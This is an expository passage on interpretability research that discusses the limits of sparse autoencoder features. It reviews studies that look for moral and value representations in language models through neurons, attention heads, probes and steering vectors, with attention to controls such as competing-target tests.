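If concepts don't line up with neurons, a researcher can try to learn a better set of units. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which came up earlier, approximate each activation at a site as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned set, called the dictionary:

activation ≈ constant + f₁ × vector₁ + f₂ × vector₂ + …

Each number f is the activation of one feature, and almost all of these numbers are 0 on a given token. Researchers train the SAE to reconstruct the activation accurately with few active features. They then inspect the texts on which a feature is active and label the feature.

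The earlier example, with three concepts encoded in two neurons, shows why SAEs are appealing. When concepts A and B are present, the neurons have the values (0.5, 0.87), which don't make either concept obvious. If an SAE had learned the three concept directions, its features for A and B would be active and its feature for C would be inactive.

The same example shows that the features depend on the dictionary. Suppose a second SAE has also learned the vector (0.5, 0.87). It can reconstruct this activation perfectly with one feature instead of two, so training for sparsity favours learning that vector if A and B often occur together. Researchers using the first SAE would find two concepts in the activation, while those using the second would find a single concept, "A with B". They couldn't tell from the activation alone which description matches what the model computes.

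Arora and colleagues list related problems with real dictionaries. In feature splitting, one concept becomes several narrower features. In absorption, a specific feature activates in place of a general one in some cases. For example, a feature for animals might not activate on "dog" because a separate dog feature does. An experiment that removed only the animal feature would then underestimate how much the model uses the concept of animals.

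Reconstructing an activation from features also leaves an error. If the real activation is (0.5, 1) and the features add up to (0.5, 0.87), the error is (0, 0.13). The model may use information in this error, and ablating a feature doesn't remove the error. Anyone testing whether a set of features is sufficient has to decide whether to keep it. Arora and colleagues included it in the circuit as an extra unit if its attribution score was high enough. A circuit of MLP neurons doesn't have this problem, because the neurons are part of the model and their activations don't need to be reconstructed.

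So far, features haven't clearly solved the problems with neurons. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found that in Gemma-2-2B, circuits of SAE features were only slightly more consistent across examples than neuron circuits, and about equally specific. The specificity gap was 28.3 per cent of the original accuracy for features and 29.7 per cent for neurons.

### Are single-token features necessary?

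Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, tested the simplest kind of feature, one that responds to a single word and its variants. It is easy to check whether a feature is active on "dog", whereas a label such as "deception" is hard to verify. For the causal tests, they selected features whose vectors matched one token's vector closely and every other token's much less well.

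They then subtracted each feature's vector, multiplied by its activation, from the residual stream wherever the feature was active, and measured the change in the logit of the feature's token. As a control, they removed random other features with similar activation strengths. Removing the single-token features lowered the logit significantly more than removing the random ones in 178 of 208 tests, each covering one layer of one model with one set of SAEs.

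"Necessary" is a strong word for this result. More than half of the features were for content nouns, and removing one of those lowered its token's logit by an average of only 0.063, which reduces the token's odds by about 6 per cent. For only 13 per cent of these features did removal change the logit by more than 0.1 in either direction. Removing features for numbers had a larger effect, lowering the logit by an average of 0.52. The test also measures only one token's logit, which can fall without changing what the model writes.

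The result depended on the SAE as well as the model. In Gemma-3-1B, the effect was significant in 9 of 26 layers with the GemmaScope SAEs and in 18 of 25 with a set called BatchTopK. In the larger Gemma-2-2B, the effect was significant in nearly every layer with both sets.

Cho and colleagues also measured the token's rank when they read the altered activation directly through the output layer. With the LlamaScope SAEs in Llama-based models, 96 to 98 per cent of tokens stayed within twice their original rank, so something else at that layer apparently carried the same information. With the GemmaScope SAEs in Gemma 2 models, 62 to 71 per cent did. Because the two sets of SAEs were tested in different models, the difference could reflect how the models store words rather than how the SAEs were trained.

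Comparisons within the Gemma models avoid that problem. Across 627 matched tokens, removing the BatchTopK feature disrupted later layers more than removing the GemmaScope feature. In a separate test that varied only the SAE's activation function, the difference was reversed, so the activation function alone doesn't seem to explain the gap. Cho and colleagues suspect other parts of the training procedure, such as the training texts or dictionary size.

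Researchers using two different SAEs can therefore reach different conclusions about the same word in the same model. For a broader concept, they would first have to establish that the two features represent the same thing, which is much harder than checking whether both respond to "dog".

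## Locating values

Researchers could say that a model "represents fairness" when it does any of three different things. Given a story about a manager who promoted her nephew over a better candidate, the model may recognise that the story is about fairness, or it may judge that the manager acted unfairly. When ranking job candidates itself, it may put the best one first even though the user has asked it to favour a friend. A model can do some of these things without the others. For example, a historian can recognise that a speech appeals to loyalty without approving of the appeal, and a model can call lying wrong and still mislead a user.

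### Concept, judgment and value held

| What a study may locate | What changing the site should alter | What else could explain the result |
|---|---|---|
| The concept of a value | Whether the model treats a text as being about fairness | A related concept such as harm, or a word such as "unfair" |
| A judgment by that value | The verdict, while the topic stays the same | Evaluation in general, including verdicts on food or manners |
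| A value the model acts on | Its choices across many situations | Another value that favours the same choices, or an instruction to play a part |

A probe with good controls can show that a model's activations encode a concept. To locate a judgment, a researcher can patch activations between two prompts on the same topic that call for opposite verdicts, then check whether the same site also affects other kinds of verdicts.

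A value the model acts on is the hardest of these to locate. Returning a lost wallet is honest, kind and required by law, so that choice alone reveals little about which value produced it. Choices in which values conflict reveal more. For example, a model that usually tells users when their business plans are poor, even if they are clearly hoping for praise, gives honesty more weight than sparing their feelings. A researcher who claims to have located that weight should be able to change it by intervening there. The change should shift the model's choices between honesty and kindness but leave its choices between kindness and loyalty roughly the same.

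The prompts also must not specify which value to follow, because a model that is good at following instructions can act out almost any value. All of this requires only a stable pattern of choices, not that the model care about anything.

### Value neurons

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding How Value Neurons Shape the Generation of Specified Values in LLMs*, looked for neurons that control four broad values defined by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz: openness to change, self-transcendence (concern for others), conservation (tradition and security) and self-enhancement (achievement and power).

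They used GPT-4o to write 640 descriptions of people who hold one of these values or its opposite, along with 15,000 questions about everyday situations. They then gave Llama-3.1-8B a description and a question, and told it to immerse itself in the described value when answering. For each MLP neuron, they added up its activations over the tokens of the prompt and counted how often the total was positive:

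δ = share of prompts with a positive total (value) − share of prompts with a positive total (opposite)

A neuron with a positive total on 52 per cent of the prompts for conservation and 48 per cent of those for its opposite has a δ of 4 percentage points. Su and colleagues kept every neuron with a δ above 3 points or below −3. In any layer, fewer than 0.4 per cent of the 14,336 neurons passed, and most of those that did were around layer 15. They conclude that a small subset of neurons strongly influences the model's values. As with the knowledge neurons, however, the number of neurons depends on the threshold. They chose 3 points because lowering the threshold meant editing more neurons, which made the model's text worse.

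To push replies towards a value, the researchers multiplied the activations of that value's neurons by 1 + 2δ and set any positive activations of the opposing neurons to zero. A neuron with a δ of 0.04 is strengthened by only 8 per cent, so silencing the opposing neurons may account for much of the effect. A language model then rated how strongly the replies expressed the value, from 1 to 5. In Llama-3.1-8B, ratings for the four values ranged from 4.08 to 4.68, compared with 3.85 to 4.42 for the best of three other methods for finding neurons. Editing random neurons made no substantial difference.

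The selection step compares prompts that ask the model to play opposite characters, so it could find neurons that respond to the character descriptions rather than to the value. Su and colleagues told GPT-4o to leave the value's keywords out of the descriptions, which removes the most obvious cue, but the two sets still describe very different people. The test questions in the editing experiments came without a description, so those results show that the neurons can influence how strongly the model's own replies express a value.

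That still doesn't show that the model acts on the value. The rating measures how much of the value appears in a reply, and a reply can include both praise for tradition and a recommendation to break with it. The controls also don't establish that the neurons are specific to one value. Comparison with random neurons shows that the selected ones are special in some way, and comparison with other methods shows that this selection works better, but neither shows whether the neurons selected for conservation also strengthen self-transcendence. Su and colleagues point out that "enjoying life" belongs to both openness to change and self-enhancement. Rating all four values after each edit would show how distinct the effects of the four groups of neurons are.

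### Values with and without an instruction

A model told to value tradition might express it through different internal mechanisms than a model that brings up tradition unasked. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (Han, Lim and colleagues, 2026) compared the two cases for ten narrower values from Schwartz's theory, such as benevolence, power and security. The models answered 26,334 opening messages from real chatbot conversations, once without special instructions and once with an instruction to prioritise a value. GPT-4o-mini then sorted the replies by whether they expressed the value.

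Han and colleagues call the contrastive vector between these two groups "intrinsic" if it comes from uninstructed replies and "prompted" if it comes from instructed ones. The intrinsic vector avoids the problem of role-play, but it may reflect differences in topic, because the replies answer different questions. Replies that express security, for example, could easily be about locks and insurance more often than the others.

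Each vector was added to the residual stream of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct while the model filled in a questionnaire with a six-point scale. Averaged over ten values and five languages, the intrinsic vector raised the score for its value by 1.74 points and the prompted vector raised it by 2.21. After each vector's projection onto the other was removed, the intrinsic vector raised the score by only 0.47 points, while the prompted vector still raised it by 1.62. Most of the intrinsic vector's effect therefore came from the part it shares with the prompted vector.

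The prompted vectors also share a component that is largely unrelated to any particular value. When Han and colleagues subtracted the intrinsic vector from the prompted one for each value, the ten differences pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.48. Steering along their mean made the model better at following unrelated instructions, such as which grammatical gender to use in a translation. An instruction to express a value therefore seems to add a general tendency to comply. The value neurons may reflect this tendency too, because Su and colleagues selected them using only instructed replies.

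The evidence on neighbouring values is mixed. In Schwartz's theory, the ten values form a circle in which similar values, such as benevolence and universalism, are close together and conflicting ones are far apart. The shared parts of the vectors roughly reproduce this circle, so they seem to carry information about what the values mean. But this also means similar values have similar vectors, so steering towards benevolence may well strengthen universalism too. On MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text-based games, the vector for power increased power-seeking and ethical violations, while the vector for benevolence reduced both, so the vectors don't all do the same thing. Comparing benevolence with universalism would be a harder and more useful test.

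Han and colleagues also came closer than Su and colleagues to testing a value the model acts on. They wrote dilemmas in which two values conflict, and had a language model compare each steered reply with an unsteered one. Adding the steering vector tended to make the replies favour the target value. To test whether the model uses the intrinsic direction without steering, they could remove it and see whether the model resolves the dilemmas differently.

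### Moral judgment or any judgment?

The prompt "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" is about a moral issue, asks for a verdict and contains the word "morally". A component that changes the answer could be responding to any of the three. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) separated these possibilities in 14 models with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

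They used 227 pairs of short phrases. The two versions of a pair differ by a few words, and one is better than the other by some standard. Of the pairs, 80 are moral, 107 involve another kind of norm and 40 are descriptive. The other norms are prudence, etiquette, aesthetics and good use of evidence. For example:

- Moral: comforting or mocking a crying child.
- Prudential: inspecting or forgetting the tent before a camping trip.
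- Etiquette: greeting or avoiding the host of a party.

The descriptive pairs are about things, such as a good or a bad harvest. Five people who didn't know the intended categories rated the pairs, and Liga and colleagues kept only the pairs for which at least four raters agreed with the intended category. The moral pairs averaged a moral rating of 2.8 on a scale from 0 to 3, and the pairs about other norms averaged 0.2. Each phrase appeared in one prompt ending in "is morally" and another ending in "is".

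Liga and colleagues measured output as the total probability of 14 approving words, such as "acceptable", minus that of 14 disapproving words. For every attention head, they copied its output from a run on the better version of a pair into a run on the worse version and recorded the change in this measure. They then divided each head's change by the sum of all heads' changes, ignoring signs, to get its share of the effect.

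Using shares instead of raw effects makes a large difference. Suppose copying one head changes the output by 0.06 on a moral pair, out of a total of 0.60 across all heads, and by 0.02 on an etiquette pair, out of a total of 0.20. Its raw effect is three times as large on the moral pair, but its share is 10 per cent on both. In an earlier comparison of moral and descriptive prompts, 442 of the 512 heads in Llama-3.2-1B had significantly different raw effects on the two, so a researcher who relied on raw effects could have labelled most of the model's heads "moral".

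For the main test, they took each model's ten heads with the largest differences in the earlier comparison and measured them on the new pairs.

| Result for the ten heads | With "morally" | Without "morally" |
|---|---|---|
| Share on moral pairs divided by share on other norms (97.5% interval) | 1.00 (0.92 to 1.07) | 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96) |
| Preference for the better version lost after mean ablation, moral pairs (median, %) | 23 | 18 |
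| The same for other norms (median, %) | 28 | 21 |

The heads contribute about as much when a model judges rudeness or carelessness as when it judges cruelty. Even without the word "morally", they carried four to five times the share of ten random heads. This comparison matters because ten unimportant heads could also contribute about equally to these judgments. On 400 scenarios from ETHICS, a benchmark published by other researchers, ablating the heads removed 37 to 39 per cent of the difference between the scores for acceptable and unacceptable acts, compared with 1 to 3 per cent for random heads.

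The heads may not be specific to norms. They carried about a fifth more of the effect on the pairs about other norms than on the descriptive pairs about things. But Liga and colleagues also tried 58 pairs in which something good or bad happens to a person, such as winning or losing a raffle. Without the word "morally", the heads' share on these pairs was the same as on the pairs about norms, so "evaluation heads" would be a better name for them than "moral heads".

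To check whether the search had found the wrong heads, Liga and colleagues selected ten new heads using half of the new moral pairs and tested them on the other half. The ratio of moral to other norms was 1.04 with the word "morally" and 0.99 without it. Heads selected in the same way on the other norms favoured those norms by about as much or more (1.01 and 1.12). This is good evidence against a group of moral heads. It doesn't rule out other specialised components, because the original ten heads account for at most about a quarter of the preference.

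### Features that follow one word

Liga and colleagues also examined 14 sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on seven of the models. An earlier search had found features in each SAE that separated moral prompts from neutral ones. For one SAE in Llama-3.2-1B, they swapped the last words of the moral and neutral prompts and measured the average activation of 91 such features.

| Prompts | Ending in "morally" | Neutral ending, such as "typically" |
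|---|---|---|
| Moral | 0.150 | 0.007 |
| Neutral | 0.096 | 0.001 |

The features respond mainly to the last word of the prompt. Moral content increases their activation, but only when "morally" is also present. The new pairs gave a similar result for all 14 SAEs. When the prompts ended in "morally", the features were 70 to 99 per cent as active on descriptive phrases as on moral ones. Removing the word from the moral phrases reduced activation to between 1 and 33 per cent of its previous level.

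The SAEs reconstruct very little of the difference between the two versions in each pair, so these models may have features for moral content that the SAEs missed. But a researcher who compared only moral prompts ending in "morally" with neutral prompts ending in "typically" could not have told a feature for morality from a feature for the word "morally".

### The concept without the verdict

The models can distinguish moral matters from other ones. When a prompt ended in "is a matter of", they gave the highest probability to the standard the human raters had chosen 81 to 92 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent by chance. The information about the standard didn't depend only on the topic. Liga and colleagues wrote pairs of phrases such as "driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt" and "driving off without fastening your own". The first is a moral matter and the second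 mainly a prudential one, although nearly all the words are the same. A probe trained on the main pairs identified the moral phrase in 90 per cent of these comparisons.

This information has only a small effect on verdicts. Liga and colleagues removed the direction associated with words for morality from one layer in each of the eight models with up to 3 billion parameters. In seven of them, this weakened the preference for the better version of a moral pair by 2 to 11 per cent, and weakened other preferences by less or not at all. The concept of morality therefore seems to be largely separate from the components that produce verdicts in these models, at least when tested using single directions and small groups of heads.

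Liga and colleagues trained a probe on the outputs of the ten evaluation heads, and it correctly identified which of the five standards applied in 83 per cent of cases. A probe on ten random heads was also right in 83 per cent of cases, so the category is readable in many parts of the model. The first result alone could have misled researchers into concluding that the evaluation heads store moral categories.

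One test presented the two versions of a pair as options A and B and ended the prompt with "I choose Option". Ablating the evaluation heads lowered the preference for the better option by a median of 24 per cent on moral pairs and 21 per cent on other norms. But it lowered the preference more than ablating any of the random sets did in only six of the 14 models for moral pairs and seven for other norms. The heads that matter for a verdict seem to matter less consistently for a choice, even though one option was obviously better. The study didn't test choices between conflicting values, and it measured completions of short English phrases rather than conversations.

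### Competing targets

Liga and colleagues compared moral content with other norms. One can also compare two moral values or theories. If a vector for Kantian ethics makes a model's answers more Kantian, one can test whether a vector for utilitarianism does too.

Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, call this the competing-target test. They built one vector for Kantian deontology, which judges an act by the rule it follows, and another for act utilitarianism, which judges it by the welfare it produces. Each vector is the difference between a model's activations when told to apply that framework to a dilemma and when told only to give a decision with reasons. The first instruction differs from the second in requesting any framework at all, as well as in requesting that particular one.

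We can separate the two differences by writing the vectors as

v_K = s + d and v_U = s − d

where s = (v_K + v_U)/2 is what they share and d = (v_K − v_U)/2 is what distinguishes them. Suppose activations have only two coordinates, one for applying some ethical framework and one for being Kantian rather than utilitarian. If v_K = (4, 1) and v_U = (4, −1), then s = (4, 0) and d = (0, 1). The squared length of each vector is 17, of which d supplies 1, or about 6 per cent. The cosine between the vectors is 0.88, so adding either one mostly tells the model to apply some framework.

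In the three models that Xu and Sun tested, d accounted for 5 to 8 per cent of the squared length. The shared part pointed in much the same direction as the vector for an instruction to apply an unnamed ethical framework. The vectors for three other ethical theories also contained this shared part, so it isn't specific to Kant and the utilitarians.

To see what this does to behaviour, they had a language model score every reply from 0 to 1 on how far it applied each framework. Suppose the scores are as follows:

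| Condition | Kantian score | Utilitarian score |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Kantian vector | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Utilitarian vector | 0.50 | 0.42 |

The Kantian vector raises the Kantian score by 0.12 compared with no steering, which would look like a success by the usual standard, but the utilitarian vector raises the same score by 0.10. The vectors' *specificity* is how much more each vector raises its own score than the other vector does, averaged over the two. Here it is (0.02 + 0.01)/2 = 0.015. Xu and Sun decided in advance that a specificity below 1/12, or about 0.083, would be too small to be useful.

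On eight dilemmas not used to build the vectors, an instruction to apply a framework raised that framework's score and lowered the other's. The gap between the scores moved by 0.75 to 1 in favour of the requested framework. But the two vectors moved both scores in the same direction, and their specificity was below 1/12 for every recipe and positive strength in the main experiment. A direct comparison of the replies, which doesn't rely on scores, found that between a twentieth and a third of them, depending on the model, were identical word for word under the two vectors at the higher strength. In two of the models, nearly all the identical replies differed from the unsteered reply, so both vectors had changed the text in exactly the same way.

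The distinguishing part here can affect the output, but it is too small to have much influence. Non-identifiable steering vectors are a separate problem, because they differ only in directions that don't affect the output.

### Could the steering just be too weak?

The vectors may have looked interchangeable simply because they had little effect. The strongest ones in the main experiment were only a sixth to a half as long as the natural difference between the two kinds of prompt, and on the new dilemmas none of them usefully raised even its own framework's score.

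Xu and Sun largely resolved this with a control that used tones. They built vectors for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone in the same way, and applied them at one and two times their natural length. Each vector moved replies towards its own tone. At twice the natural length, the pair's specificity reached 1/12 in all three models, which was 25–40% of what tone instructions achieved. At that strength, the framework vectors reached at most about a sixth of the effect of instructions, and both still moved replies in the same direction. The test can therefore detect specific vectors, and weak steering can't be the whole explanation. However, tones were an easier case because optimism and pessimism are opposites, while a Kantian and a utilitarian can condemn the same lie for different reasons.

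Steering along d alone worked better. At its natural length, d separated the frameworks no better than a random direction, but scaling it up produced 25–40% of the effect of instructions before the text deteriorated. So the activations contain a direction that distinguishes the frameworks, but the shared part mostly masks it when the standard method is used.

Another experiment helps explain why instructions work so much better. Xu and Sun replaced the activations at the last token of a neutral prompt, in every layer, with those from a prompt that requested a framework. The model then made the same next-token prediction as it did with the request, but the rest of its reply showed at most a tenth of the instruction's effect. The model presumably keeps attending to the instruction's tokens as it generates the reply, so no single position contains the whole request.

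The study is small, covering two theories and three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Xu and Sun repeated the main comparison on 24 further dilemmas and got the same result, but most of the other experiments used only the original eight. Language models did all the scoring. A second scoring model agreed only weakly with the first about how Kantian a reply was, although its scores led to the same conclusions. The scores cover the reasons in a reply and don't show what the models would choose when the two theories require different acts. The experiment therefore tests how the models reason with a framework, not whether they hold it.

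Even so, nearly every study that steers a model towards a value could use the competing-target test, because it needs only one more vector and one more score.

### Moral foundations

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) reports more positive results. The researchers studied the five foundations of Moral Foundations Theory (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity) in 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For each foundation, they built contrastive vectors from about 200 short scenarios, using scenarios about the other foundations or breaches of social convention as the contrast.

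The scenarios about conventions control for a neighbouring concept. Of the earlier studies that Liga and colleagues discuss, only the one by Yu and colleagues compares moral content with another kind of norm. Yu and colleagues also tested the vectors on Reddit posts that human readers had labelled. In all seven base models (models without further training as assistants), the projections of posts about a moral foundation differed significantly from those of posts about ordinary social norms.

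Yu and colleagues call the foundations "highly separable", which seems too strong. They report AUCs above 0.55 at the layer where each foundation separated best, and guessing would give 0.5. The vectors carry some information about the concepts, but for some foundations the overlap must be considerable.

The steering results are clearer. The more strongly a foundation's vector was added, the higher the model scored for that foundation on a moral questionnaire, and subtracting the vector lowered the score. This happened for 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation. The researchers also picked ten SAE features for each foundation by comparing the features' vectors with the contrast between the foundation and social conventions. In 17 of 20 combinations, steering with these features had a larger effect than steering with the whole vector.

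The control with social conventions doesn't show that the steering vectors are specific to individual foundations. A feature for "moral rather than conventional" would fit all five foundations, and adding it could raise all five scores. To show that the care vector is specific to care, one would have to compare its effect on the care score with the fairness vector's effect on the same score, as Xu and Sun did with their frameworks. A score that rises steadily with a vector's strength shows that the vector reliably affects that score, but not whether it also affects the others.

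The same vectors also shifted the models' scores on a questionnaire about Schwartz's values and on a question about political ideology, in ways that fit earlier findings about people. Vectors that reflected only the wording of one questionnaire would probably not do this. But these results also show that each vector affects much more than the moral foundation it is named after.

### Reading value priorities

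Questionnaires like these are the most common way to measure a model's value priorities, but priorities are relative. If a steering vector simply made the model agree more with every description, raising its ratings for all ten of Schwartz's values by two points, the target value's score would rise but the order of the values would stay the same. Researchers therefore need to compare the target's increase with the average increase for the other values. The same applies to the questionnaire results for intrinsic and prompted values.

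Choices avoid part of this problem, since choosing one option means rejecting another. In *BACH-V*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested whether probes trained on abstract descriptions of a value also detect it in concrete events and choices. They used six models with 3 to 9 billion parameters and ten values, including curiosity, courage, equality and patriotism. They trained each probe on short explanations of sentences. Half of these sentences were general statements about the value, such as what patriotism requires, and the other half were unrelated to it. They then applied the probes to stories and to the reasoning behind decisions.

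Every statement about a value named it, so a probe could have learned to detect the name. The stories make this less likely. One describes children who find a hidden diary and spend hours deciphering it, without mentioning curiosity. In all six models, scores were higher when the probe and the text concerned the same value, even compared with the strongest mismatch. Because the ten values include some similar ones, such as curiosity and courage, this is the best-controlled evidence among these studies that models represent the concepts of particular values.

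Zhang and colleagues then steered the models along the probes' directions. This changed whether the models considered a value relevant to an event and which of two actions they chose, but not whether they considered a value relevant to an abstract description of it. The researchers suggest that abstract values may act as "stable anchors", but they also mention a simpler explanation. The models were already nearly certain about the abstract descriptions, which left little room for change, whereas the researchers had removed events with very one-sided answers.

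The effect of steering on choices comes closer to measuring a value the model acts on than a questionnaire score does, but the steering experiments again lack a control for neighbouring values. They varied only the strength of the vector for the value being tested. In one of the paper's examples, a model can search for hidden treasure or return home safely, and choosing to search counts as curiosity. A vector for courage might well lead to the same choice. To tell the two values apart, the options would have to set curiosity against courage, for instance by offering a safe library full of old maps and a dangerous climb with nothing new at the top.
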